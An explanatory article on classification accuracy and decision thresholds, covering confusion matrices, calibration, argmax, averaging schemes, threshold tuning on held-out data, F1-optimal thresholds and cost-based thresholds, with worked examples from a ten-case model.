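# Accuracy as a metric for probabilistic classifiers, and how the decision threshold changes what it measures

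## How predicted probabilities become an accuracy figure

Accuracy is the share of cases to which a classifier gives the correct label. If a spam filter sorts 1,000 messages and puts 970 of them in the right folder, its accuracy is 97%. Many classifiers produce probabilities rather than labels, so someone has to turn each probability into a label before measuring accuracy. The usual method is to set a threshold at 50%, so that a message with a 51% probability of being spam goes in the spam folder and a message with 49% does not. Accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the threshold, and changing the threshold alone can raise or lower it.

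### From a probability to a label

A probabilistic classifier is a model that outputs a probability for each class. With two classes, it only needs to output p, the probability that the case is positive (y = 1), because the probability that the case is negative (y = 0) is 1 − p. The positive class is the class of interest, which in medicine is usually the unwanted outcome. For example, the ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its running example, with data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

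Logistic regression is the textbook method for producing such a probability. It takes a weighted sum of measured features, z = w·x + b, where x holds the features and training fits the numbers w and b to past data. It then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, point out that logistic regression is, strictly speaking, not a classifier. It becomes one when someone chooses a threshold t and labels a case positive if p > t and negative otherwise. They call the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". Changing it moves the boundary between the two labels but doesn't change w, b or any predicted probability. Solving p > t for z gives z > ln(t / (1 − t)), so the boundary is at z = 0 when t = 0.5 and at about z = −2.2 when t = 0.1.

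Under the strict inequality p > t, a case whose p exactly equals t counts as negative. Bandeira and colleagues count such cases as positive. The choice almost never matters for probabilities with many decimals, but with rounded ones it can change the predicted class of a case or two.

### Counting right and wrong labels

Once every case has a label, it falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

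| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Truly negative** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all n cases that are truly positive, π = (TP + FN) / n. It does not depend on the model or the threshold. Sensitivity, also called recall in machine learning, is the share of truly positive cases that are labeled positive, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that are labeled negative, TN / (TN + FP).

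Accuracy is (TP + TN) / n. Another way to write it is as a mean of zeros and ones, which is the form in scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, a chapter of the user guide to a popular Python library for machine learning:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the true class of case i, ŷᵢ is its predicted label, and 1(·) equals one when the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. One minus accuracy is the error rate, or mean zero-one loss. At the usual threshold of 0.5, positive cases with p = 0.49 and p = 0.01 both score zero, although the first is just below the threshold.

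Ten cases are enough to see all of this at work. Suppose four are positive and six negative, and a classifier, Model A, gives them these probabilities:

| True class | p | Label at t = 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.9 | positive | 1 |
| positive | 0.8 | positive | 1 |
| positive | 0.7 | positive | 1 |
| positive | 0.4 | negative | 0 |
| negative | 0.6 | positive | 0 |
| negative | 0.3 | negative | 1 |
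| negative | 0.2 | negative | 1 |
| negative | 0.2 | negative | 1 |
| negative | 0.1 | negative | 1 |
| negative | 0.1 | negative | 1 |

At a threshold of t = 0.5, the classifier produces three true positives, one false negative, one false positive and five true negatives. Eight of the ten predicted labels are correct, so accuracy is 0.8. Sensitivity is 3/4, specificity is 5/6 and prevalence is 0.4.

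Those three ratios determine accuracy completely. The share of cases that are true positives, TP/n, is the share that are positive times the share of those that get a positive label, which is π × sensitivity. By the same reasoning TN/n is (1 − π) × specificity. Adding the two gives

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

For Model A that is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, as before.

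Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative cases in the test set. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, warn that this can mislead. One of their examples is a study of the exercise electrocardiogram, a stress test for coronary disease, in 350 patients. The test was positive for 137 of the 227 patients with the disease and negative for 112 of the 123 without it, giving a sensitivity of 60.4%, a specificity of 91.1% and an accuracy of 71.1%. The weights, however, depended on whom the researchers recruited. If they had recruited fewer patients with the disease, specificity, the higher of the two figures, would have counted for more, and the same test would have had a higher accuracy.

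### Calibration and discrimination

Predicted probabilities can be assessed for calibration and discrimination before anyone applies a threshold. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the cases given p = 0.7 turn out positive. Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive from negative cases, regardless of the scores' numerical values. Van Calster and colleagues treat the two as separate domains of performance, since a model can be good at either and poor at the other, and they note that both affect the quality of the labels a threshold produces.

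Model A discriminates well. Its four positives and six negatives form 24 positive-negative pairs, and the positive case has the higher p in 23 of them. The exception is the positive at 0.4 paired with the negative at 0.6. The share of pairs ranked correctly, 0.96 for Model A, is called the c statistic or the area under the ROC curve; ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is harder to judge from ten cases. The crudest check compares the average prediction with the prevalence, and Model A does fine on it, with an average prediction of 0.43 and a prevalence of 0.40.

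Poor calibration and poor discrimination can produce the same accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100. Doing the same to Model A makes it badly calibrated but doesn't change its ranking, which is still correct for 23 of 24 pairs. The highest probability becomes 0.009, so no case passes 0.5, every case is labelled negative, and accuracy drops to 0.6. Accuracy is also 0.6 if every case is given a probability of 0.4 instead. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the cases are positive, but they have no discrimination.

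The two failures produce the same accuracy but call for different responses. A threshold of 0.005 would recover all of Model A's original labels from the shrunken scores, but no threshold can separate ten cases that all score 0.4.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes there is normally no threshold. The model outputs K probabilities that sum to one, and the case gets the label of the class with the largest probability, a rule known as argmax. In *Multiclass threshold-based classification*, Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino (2025) write that people routinely adjust the threshold of a two-class model after training but have no built-in way to do the same with argmax.

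For two classes, argmax and a threshold of 0.5 are the same rule, because p is larger than 1 − p exactly when p is above 0.5. With more than two classes, argmax can pick a class whose probability is below 0.5. The highest of K probabilities must be at least 1/K, because they sum to one, but it may be barely more than that. If four classes get 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, argmax picks the class with 0.26, and accuracy counts that prediction the same way as one made with a probability of 0.97. With a thousand classes, a probability just over 0.001 can be enough for a class to be picked.

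If the model's probabilities are the true ones, label k is correct with probability p_k, so picking the label with the largest probability gives the best chance of being right. *Multiclass Learning with Simplex Coding* (2012) identifies argmax over the true class probabilities as the Bayes rule, which has the lowest possible risk of misclassification. A model with exactly correct probabilities therefore has an expected accuracy equal to its average winning probability. For Model A, the winning probabilities (the larger of p and 1 − p) average 0.77, close to its accuracy of 0.8, though a test of ten cases could hardly distinguish the two. Real models only estimate the true probabilities, and to the extent that the estimates are off, argmax is no longer guaranteed to give the lowest risk.

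Marchetti and colleagues show that argmax is a special case of a rule in which each class has its own threshold and the thresholds sum to one. The rule subtracts each class's threshold from its score and picks the class with the largest remainder. If every threshold is 1/K, this is plain argmax. If there are two classes with thresholds 1 − t and t, it is the familiar rule p > t. Other thresholds can select a class that doesn't have the highest score. For example, with scores of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and thresholds of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the remainders are −0.05, 0.017 and 0.033, so the third class wins. The scores then no longer serve as probabilities, and Marchetti and colleagues explicitly replace that interpretation with a geometric one. In their small three-class illustration, equal thresholds misclassify 7 points, while two other settings misclassify 8 and 10 on the same data.

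Some tests with many classes use a looser standard, top-k accuracy, which counts a case as correct if the true class is among the k classes with the highest scores. Ordinary accuracy is top-1 accuracy. The choice of k can change the figure a lot. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) reports 68.5% top-1 accuracy and 88.4% top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet challenge for a re-implementation of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network.

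### What "mean accuracy" averages over

Papers and software manuals often report a "mean accuracy", but the phrase has several incompatible meanings, which differ in what is weighted equally in the average.

Every classifier in scikit-learn has a method called `score`, whose description in *sklearn.base.ClassifierMixin* is "Return the mean accuracy on the given test data and labels". This is the mean of the zeros and ones in the formula above, so "mean accuracy" is the same as accuracy. For model A, it is 0.8.

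Elsewhere it is the class. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a picture, each pixel is a case, and researchers distinguish "pixel accuracy" from "mean accuracy". *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* has a formula for each. Let nᵢᵢ be the number of pixels of class i with the correct label and tᵢ the total number of pixels of class i. Then

pixel accuracy = Σ nᵢᵢ / Σ tᵢ

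mean accuracy = (1/K) × Σ (nᵢᵢ / tᵢ)

Scikit-learn would return pixel accuracy. Mean accuracy is the share of pixels classified correctly within each class, averaged across classes, so a class with a hundred pixels counts as much as one with a million.

Accuracy averaged over cases can differ greatly from accuracy averaged over classes. Suppose a test set holds 90 photographs of cats, 5 of foxes and 5 of badgers, and a classifier gets every cat, one fox and no badgers right. The accuracy of these predictions is 91/100 = 0.91 averaged over cases, but (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.40 averaged over classes. The gap is smaller but still large in the segmentation work, where the best network, FCN-8s, had a pixel accuracy of 90.3% and a mean accuracy of 75.9% on the same images. About three quarters of the labels in that dataset are background.

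They can also disagree about which model is better. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* includes results for two versions of an earlier network by Farabet and colleagues on SIFT Flow, a collection of 2,688 images with 33 categories such as "bridge" and "sun". The training of one version drew on all classes equally, while the other saw them at their natural frequencies:

| Training samples | Average over pixels | Average over classes |
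|---|---|---|
| Equal across classes | 72.3% | 50.8% |
| Natural frequencies | 78.5% | 29.6% |

A different model is best in each column. With two classes, the average over classes is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is called balanced accuracy. Model A's balanced accuracy is 0.79.

Accuracy can also be computed within groups of cases and then averaged, so that each group has equal weight. *Comparison of Semantic Segmentation Approaches for Horizon/Sky Line Detection* (2018), which compares methods for finding the sky in photographs, computes the share of correct pixels in each image and then averages over images. If all the images are the same size, this equals pixel accuracy; otherwise, a small image counts as much as a large one. In cross-validation, the groups are folds. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the one left out, and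 repeats until each part has been used for testing. scikit-learn's function for this returns one score per fold, and people usually quote the average. Test suites for language models often average over tasks in the same way.

The average of per-group accuracies equals the accuracy over all cases only if the groups are the same size or accuracy is uncorrelated with group size. If a model gets 9 of 10 questions right on a short task and 20 of 40 on a long one, its average accuracy over the two tasks is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, but its accuracy over all 50 questions is 29/50 = 0.58.

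Accuracy has another meaning when a case can have several labels at once, as when a news article is about both politics and finance. For such cases, scikit-learn computes subset accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if its entire set of labels is right. The guide's example has two cases with two possible labels each. The predictions get three of the four labels right, but the score is 0.5 because only one case has both labels right. The documentation describes this as a "harsh metric", and it becomes harsher as the number of labels grows. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of ten labels, independently, gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

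Accuracy is also reported under other names. If each case has exactly one label, micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 over all classes are identical to accuracy. Every wrong prediction is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class, so the total numbers of false positives and false negatives across all classes are equal.

### The default cut in scikit-learn

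Many accuracy figures are computed with scikit-learn, so its defaults matter. Scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* divides classification into a statistical problem and a decision problem. For example, estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, while choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision that depends on more than the forecast.

The software's `predict_proba` method returns probabilities, and its `predict` method returns labels. `predict` applies a fixed rule, labeling a case positive if its probability is greater than 0.5. In the guide's example, a small decision tree gives the first four cases positive-class probabilities of 0.06, 0.06, 0.9583 and 0.9583, so `predict` labels them 0, 0, 1 and 1. Some models output a decision score instead of a probability, and for these the threshold is zero. In logistic regression the two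 thresholds are equivalent, because a score of z = 0 corresponds to a probability of p = 0.5.

The score method uses the output of predict, so it computes accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 without the caller specifying one. The maintainers write that such hard-coded rules are "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". Their example is tumour detection, where a missed cancer is much worse than a further test and doctors may want a positive label at probabilities well below one half.

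The worked example for scikit-learn's *FixedThresholdClassifier*, a tool for setting the threshold by hand, shows how much the default threshold can hide. It fits a logistic regression to artificial data in which about one case in ten is positive and tests it on 250 held-out cases, 26 of them positive. At the default threshold, the model correctly identifies 7 of the 26 positives and wrongly labels 7 negatives as positive. Its accuracy is 224/250, or 89.6%, the same as labelling every case negative would give. At a threshold of 0.1, the same model identifies 20 of the 26 positives, and its accuracy falls to 81.6%.

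Accuracy at 0.5 is also used to choose models. Scikit-learn's LogisticRegressionCV, which uses cross-validation to decide how strongly to regularise a logistic regression, picks the setting with the best accuracy unless the user specifies another metric. According to the release notes for *Version 1.9* (2026), the default will change in version 1.11 to log loss, which scores the probabilities themselves. The maintainers consider log loss "a much better default" because it matches what logistic regression minimises in training.

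## How accuracy changes as the threshold moves

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is one point on the curve of accuracy against threshold. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, a fixed model's predictions switch from positive to negative. Each switch raises accuracy if the case is truly negative and lowers it if the case is truly positive, so the shape of the curve depends on the probabilities the model assigns to cases in each class.

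### Accuracy as a function of t

Let F₁(t) be the share of truly positive cases with p ≤ t, and F₀(t) the share of truly negative cases with p ≤ t. Sensitivity at threshold t is then 1 − F₁(t) and specificity is F₀(t), which gives

A(t) = π × (1 − F₁(t)) + (1 − π) × F₀(t)

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) write accuracy in this form in *Threshold Choice Methods*. They argue that a model has no definite expected loss until the method for choosing t is fixed, because the same scores can give very different error rates depending on t.

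In a large population with smooth score densities f₁ and f₀, the slope of the accuracy curve at threshold t is (1 − π) f₀(t) − π f₁(t). Accuracy therefore rises with t where cases with probabilities near t are mostly negative, and falls where they are mostly positive. At a peak, positive and negative cases near t are equally common.

On a finite sample the curve is a step function, because no case changes its label while t moves between two neighbouring values of p. A sample of m cases has 2^m conceivable labellings, but a single threshold can produce at most m + 1 of them, as Lachiche and Flach (2003), in *Improving accuracy and cost of two-class and multi-class probabilistic classifiers*, point out. For ten cases that is 11 out of 1,024. Model A has two pairs of tied probabilities, so it has only nine:

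| t | Same labels for t from | True positives | True negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.35 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 3 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |

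Accuracy has two equally high peaks, near thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65, and the default threshold lies in the dip between them. Because the peaks are equal, the order in which a search tries thresholds determines which peak it selects. Lachiche and Flach's algorithm starts at the highest score and switches only when accuracy improves, so it would select a threshold near 0.65, or near 0.35 if it started from the lowest score instead.

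We can infer little about new cases from either answer, because each peak depends on a single case, the positive at 0.4 or the negative at 0.6. Suppose Model A is calibrated and the population contains equal numbers of cases at each of these ten probabilities. Then 60% of the cases at 0.4 are negative, so a threshold of 0.35, which labels them all positive, is wrong about most of them. Accuracy in the population is 0.75 at thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65, and 0.77 at 0.5. The sample of ten reversed this order because the cases at 0.4 and 0.6 both had the less likely outcome, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

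The best cutoff in a sample of 100 people can be far from the best cutoff in the population. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues showed this in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024). They pooled 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, and treated the pool as the population. Its best cutoff was a score of 8 or higher. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and found the best cutoff in each. It ranged from 2 to 21 and was 8 in only 17% of the samples. With 1,000 people per sample, it ranged from 5 to 11 and was 8 in only a third. Their criterion was sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which peaks at the same cutoff as balanced accuracy. One person in ten in the pool had major depression, so a sample of 100 typically had about ten cases from which to estimate sensitivity.

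### Why 0.5 is best for calibrated probabilities

If a model is calibrated, a share p of the cases it gives probability p are positive. A positive label for these cases is therefore right with probability p and a negative label with probability 1 − p, so no rule that uses only p can be right more often than max(p, 1 − p). A threshold of t = 0.5, which labels a case positive exactly when p > 0.5, achieves this maximum for every value of p. Its expected accuracy is therefore the highest possible for such a rule, and equals the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all cases.

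Any other threshold gives the worse label to the cases that lie between it and 0.5. Each of those cases loses the difference between p and 1 − p, so

A(0.5) − A(t) = E[ |2p − 1| × 1(p lies between t and 0.5) ]

The right-hand side is never negative, which completes the proof. For Model A, one case in ten has p = 0.4, which lies between the thresholds 0.35 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 reduces expected accuracy on these cases by 0.2, so overall accuracy falls by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, from 0.77 to 0.75.

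*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves a more general version, in which the two kinds of error may be weighted differently and the best threshold depends on the weights. When the weights are equal, the best threshold is one half.

The formula also shows how little a small error in the threshold matters. Suppose a calibrated model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

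A(t) = 0.75 − (t − 0.5)²

Accuracy is 75% at a threshold of 0.5, 74% at 0.4 or 0.6, and 71% at 0.3. The curve is flat near its peak because cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5 are about equally likely to belong to either class, so their labels hardly affect expected accuracy. This flatness is one reason the best threshold varies so much from sample to sample.

The result applies to rules that use p alone. Calibration concerns averages, so cases with the same p can have different true probabilities. If half of the cases at p = 0.4 have a true probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.7, the model is still calibrated at that value, and its best accuracy on them is 60%. A model that could tell the two halves apart would reach 80%. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, call this variation among cases with the same score the grouping loss,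 which no choice of threshold can remove.

### How miscalibration moves the best threshold

When a model is miscalibrated, its score s differs from the true frequency of positives. The calibration curve c(s) is the share of positives among cases with score s. The best label for a case is positive when c(s) is above 0.5, regardless of s. If c(s) increases with s, a single threshold at the score where c(s) crosses 0.5 gives every case its best label.

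For instance, squaring every probability from the calibrated model with evenly spread probabilities gives cases with an even chance of being positive a score of 0.25. The best threshold is then 0.25, which still gives 75% accuracy. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 labels every case with a true probability below 0.71 negative, and accuracy drops to 70.7%. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification* notes that adding a constant a to every probability has the same effect on the labels as lowering the threshold by a. If a model's probabilities are all 0.1 too high, subtracting 0.1 from each one therefore gives the same labels as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6.

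Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the general result that recalibrating the scores and then cutting at 0.5 gives the same labels as cutting the original scores where the calibration curve crosses 0.5, as long as the curve never decreases. Choosing the best threshold therefore amounts to recalibrating the model only at the score where the true frequency is 50%, and it leaves every other probability as wrong as before. If the curve falls somewhere, so that cases scoring 0.3 are mostly positive and cases scoring 0.6 are mostly negative, no threshold gives both groups their majority label, though recalibrating and then cutting at 0.5 would.

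A miscalibrated score causes a loss only when it falls on the other side of the decision threshold from c(s), the calibrated probability for that score. The loss grows with the distance between c(s) and the ideal threshold, and for accuracy it averages 2 × |c(s) − 0.5| per case. For example, a model that gives 0.99 to cases that are positive 60% of the time is badly overconfident but loses no accuracy, because both probabilities lead to a positive prediction. Giving 0.45 to cases that are positive 70% of the time is a smaller calibration error, but it lowers accuracy on those cases by 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3.

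Moving the threshold can have a large effect on the accuracy of naive Bayes classifiers. These classifiers multiply the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, which distorts the probabilities when the features are dependent. Lachiche and Flach learned the threshold from data instead of using 0.5. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 79.7% for predicting whether candidate Alzheimer's drugs inhibit amine reuptake, but only from 74.4% to 74.9% for predicting whether they have low toxicity.

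*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) tests a detector that reads the reasoning of language models and flags it as harmful when the summed probability of two classes exceeds a threshold. Averaged over the models tested, accuracy was 75.4% at a threshold of 0.1 and 88.4% at 0.9, and for most models it kept improving as the threshold rose. A calibrated detector would be most accurate near 0.5, so the probabilities were probably too high. The best threshold differed between models, and using 0.7 for all of them was 2.2 points less accurate than choosing the best threshold for each model after seeing the results. Higher thresholds also delayed the first warning, sometimes by more than a thousand tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), and accuracy doesn't measure this delay.

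### Changes that leave accuracy the same

Accuracy at a given threshold depends only on which side of the threshold each case's predicted probability falls on, so changing the probabilities without moving any across the threshold leaves accuracy unchanged. For example, if Model A's four scores above 0.5 all became 0.51 and the other six became 0.49, its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 would still be 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the four scores became 0.999 and the other six became 0.001.

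The order of the cases on one side of the threshold doesn't affect accuracy either. Suppose the positive case at 0.9 and the negative case at 0.6 swap scores. Model A's most confident prediction is now wrong, and the share of positive-negative pairs it ranks correctly falls from 23/24 to 20/24, but accuracy stays at 0.8. Calibration and discrimination can therefore both get worse without changing accuracy.

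Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident neural networks, is the best-known change of this kind. It multiplies a model's raw scores by one positive number β before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this multiplies the log-odds z = ln(p / (1 − p)) by β. Since βz has the same sign as z, every case stays on the same side of p = 0.5. With β = 3, Model A's 0.9 becomes 0.999, its 0.6 becomes 0.77 and its 0.4 becomes 0.23, but all ten labels stay the same at t = 0.5. Labels can change at other thresholds. At t = 0.35, the positive case that moved from 0.4 to 0.23 gets a negative label, and accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

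With more than two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes and therefore the argmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear rescaling method that never changes a predicted label. More flexible linear methods, such as Platt scaling, can change labels. Platt scaling replaces z by βz + b, which moves the point that maps to 0.5 from z = 0 to z = −b/β. For a two-class model, applying it and then cutting at 0.5 is therefore another way of moving the threshold.

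Temperature scaling doesn't change the labels a classifier predicts at a threshold of 0.5. Mattei and Loureiro recommend it for very accurate classifiers, whose labels are worth keeping. Leaving the labels unchanged is a limitation for a model whose calibration curve crosses one half at a score of 0.25. Temperature scaling may improve that model's probabilities on average, but its accuracy at 0.5 will be as low as before.

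### Tuning the threshold on held-out data

In practice no one knows the calibration curve, so people search for the best threshold empirically. They fit the model on one part of the data, compute the chosen metric at many thresholds on a second part, and keep the threshold with the best result. They then measure performance on a third part that they have not used yet.

Scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* class automates all of this except the final measurement. By default it tries 100 thresholds in five-fold cross-validation, keeps the best one, and refits the model on all the training data. Its default metric is balanced accuracy, so anyone who wants the highest accuracy has to select that metric instead. The documentation's example tests a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 250 artificial cases, 26 of them positive. Tuning lowers the threshold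 from 0.5 to 0.342, so the classifier finds 17 positives instead of 12 but wrongly flags 11 negatives instead of 3. Balanced accuracy rises from about 0.72 to 0.80, while accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.92.

The software also lets users tune the threshold of a model they have already fitted, but the documentation warns against doing this on the data used for fitting. A model's scores usually separate positives from negatives more widely on its training cases than on new ones, so a threshold that suits the training cases may not suit new ones. Lachiche and Flach ran into this problem when they tuned on training data. On one version of a task about predicting which compounds cause mutations, accuracy on new cases fell from 83.0% at the default threshold to 73.9% at the tuned one, which they attributed to overfitting.

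Tuning the threshold on the test set makes the reported performance too high, even if the chosen threshold is sensible. The best result among many candidates is the maximum of several noisy numbers, and on average that maximum exceeds the true value even if all the candidates are equally good. For K equally good candidates with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the excess is at most about σ × √(2 ln K). *Winning by Peeking* (2026) applies this formula to a program that tried about 40 models in a minute and kept the one with the best test score. Across the classification datasets, the upper bound on the inflation was 1.3 percentage points, while the program's median lead over its better competitor was 0.10 points.

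Choosing the best of many thresholds on the test data usually inflates measured accuracy less than choosing the best of many separate models. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 give different labels only to the cases scored between them, so neighbouring thresholds make almost the same errors, and trying a hundred thresholds gives far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky result. The amount of inflation depends mostly on the number of cases in the smaller class. Levis and colleagues found that choosing the cutoff and measuring performance on the same people overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. When they fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance, the average error was below one point at every sample size.

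*CARE-X* (2026), which describes a model that reads X-ray images, gives an example of a small bias. Its developers first chose thresholds on the same 1,047 images they used for evaluation, then chose them again with cross-validation. Sensitivity and specificity changed by at most 0.038 for the four conditions they checked. They left out a fifth condition, wrongly placed tubes and lines, because only 38 images showed it and the threshold would have been unstable, but the original figures for that condition were also the most likely to be inflated.

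### The study of 45 tasks

In August 2026, Musayev's *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* tested whether the size of a model's calibration error predicts the gain from tuning its threshold, and found no useful relationship. Calibration error should predict this gain if the best threshold moves because the model is miscalibrated.

The study covers 45 two-class tasks, with between 1.5 and 178 negatives for every positive. Musayev trained four kinds of model on each task: logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and a small neural network. Musayev ran each combination three times, using a different third of the data as the test set each time, and used a separate validation set, taken from the remaining data, to pick the best of 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Musayev then compared the same fitted model on the test set at the tuned threshold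 and at 0.5, for a total of 45 × 4 × 3 = 540 paired runs.

The metric was F1, which is common when positives are rare:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. True negatives don't appear in the formula, so the easy negatives that make up most of an unbalanced dataset don't raise the score.

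Tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average. When the three runs for each task and model were averaged, 138 of the 180 combinations improved and 31 got worse. Random forests gained the most (0.101) and neural networks the least (0.035). On a well-known dataset of credit-card fraud, however, tuning a random forest had made no difference, and Musayev's main argument is that researchers should not generalise from a single dataset. The gain also varied with class balance: it was slightly negative with fewer than 5 negatives per positive, peaked at 0.120 with 15 to 40, and fell to 0.045 above 100. Musayev suspects that the validation sets for the most imbalanced tasks had too few positives to locate a good threshold.

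Musayev measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, validation cases are grouped into bins by predicted probability, and the gaps between the average prediction and the share of positives in each bin are averaged, weighted by the number of cases. Over the 540 runs, the correlation between this error and the gain in F1 was −0.087, which is close to zero and negative, not positive as expected. The neural networks had the largest calibration error, 0.086 against 0.012 to 0.027 for the other models, and the smallest gain. The correlation was modestly positive, at 0.26, only within gradient boosting.

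This need not contradict the theory, because the theorem about 0.5 concerns accuracy and the study measured F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. The argument is roughly as follows. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of actual and predicted positives. The number of actual positives is fixed, so predicting positive for one more case, with probability p of being positive, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, so the best threshold is p = F1/2. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5, and it is 0.3 for a model whose highest F1 is 0.6.

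Tuning the threshold for F1 can raise F1 a lot even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 cases a probability of 0.4, of which 40 are positive, and 900 cases a probability of 0.02, of which 18 are positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the model labels every case negative, so F1 is zero and accuracy is 94.2%. At a threshold of 0.25, it correctly labels 40 of the 58 positives but also produces 60 false positives. F1 rises to 0.51 and accuracy falls to 92.2%.

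A second explanation would apply even if the study had measured accuracy. The expected calibration error averages over all probabilities, whereas the best threshold depends only on where the calibration curve crosses one value. An overconfident model of the kind that temperature scaling corrects can have a large calibration error even though its best threshold for accuracy is still 0.5. In unbalanced data, most cases in the average also have probabilities near zero, far from any plausible threshold. Noise probably weakens the correlation further, since the chosen threshold and the calibration error are both estimated from the same limited validation set.

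The study undermines the practice of checking the calibration error first and tuning the threshold only if that error is high. The evidence is narrow, though, because thirty of the tasks are synthetic and the other fifteen come from three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. Musayev recommends tuning every time, since it takes only one pass over a fitted model and does little harm when it doesn't help.

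Using a generic threshold can noticeably worsen a classifier's performance. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which evaluates a detector of alignment failures in AI systems on 31 benchmarks, reports that fitting the threshold on ten labelled examples recovers most of the F1 lost by using a generic one. Ten examples can be enough when the starting threshold is far off, because almost any move in the right direction helps. However, thresholds chosen by cross-validation failed on 10 of the 31 benchmarks, in some cases by doing no better than flagging everything.

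*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) proposes a more direct check, which compares the cost at the theoretically optimal threshold with the cost at the best threshold found on held-out data. With equal costs, this is the difference in accuracy between t = 0.5 and the tuned threshold, and it measures miscalibration at the only point that affects the labels.

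## The error costs that a threshold assumes

A threshold of 0.5 maximizes a calibrated model's expected accuracy because accuracy counts every error equally. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the threshold that minimizes expected harm differs from 0.5 and depends on how much harm each kind does.

### The cost-minimising threshold

Let a false positive cost C_FP and a false negative cost C_FN, and let correct labels cost nothing. The costs may be in money, time or the severity of an illness. For a case with a calibrated probability p, a positive label is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A negative label has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The positive label is cheaper when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

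p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = c

The cost share c is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of one false positive and one false negative. The best threshold is t = c. If a false negative costs three times as much as a false positive, c is 1/4, and every case with a predicted probability above 25% should get a positive label, even though most cases just above 25% are negative.

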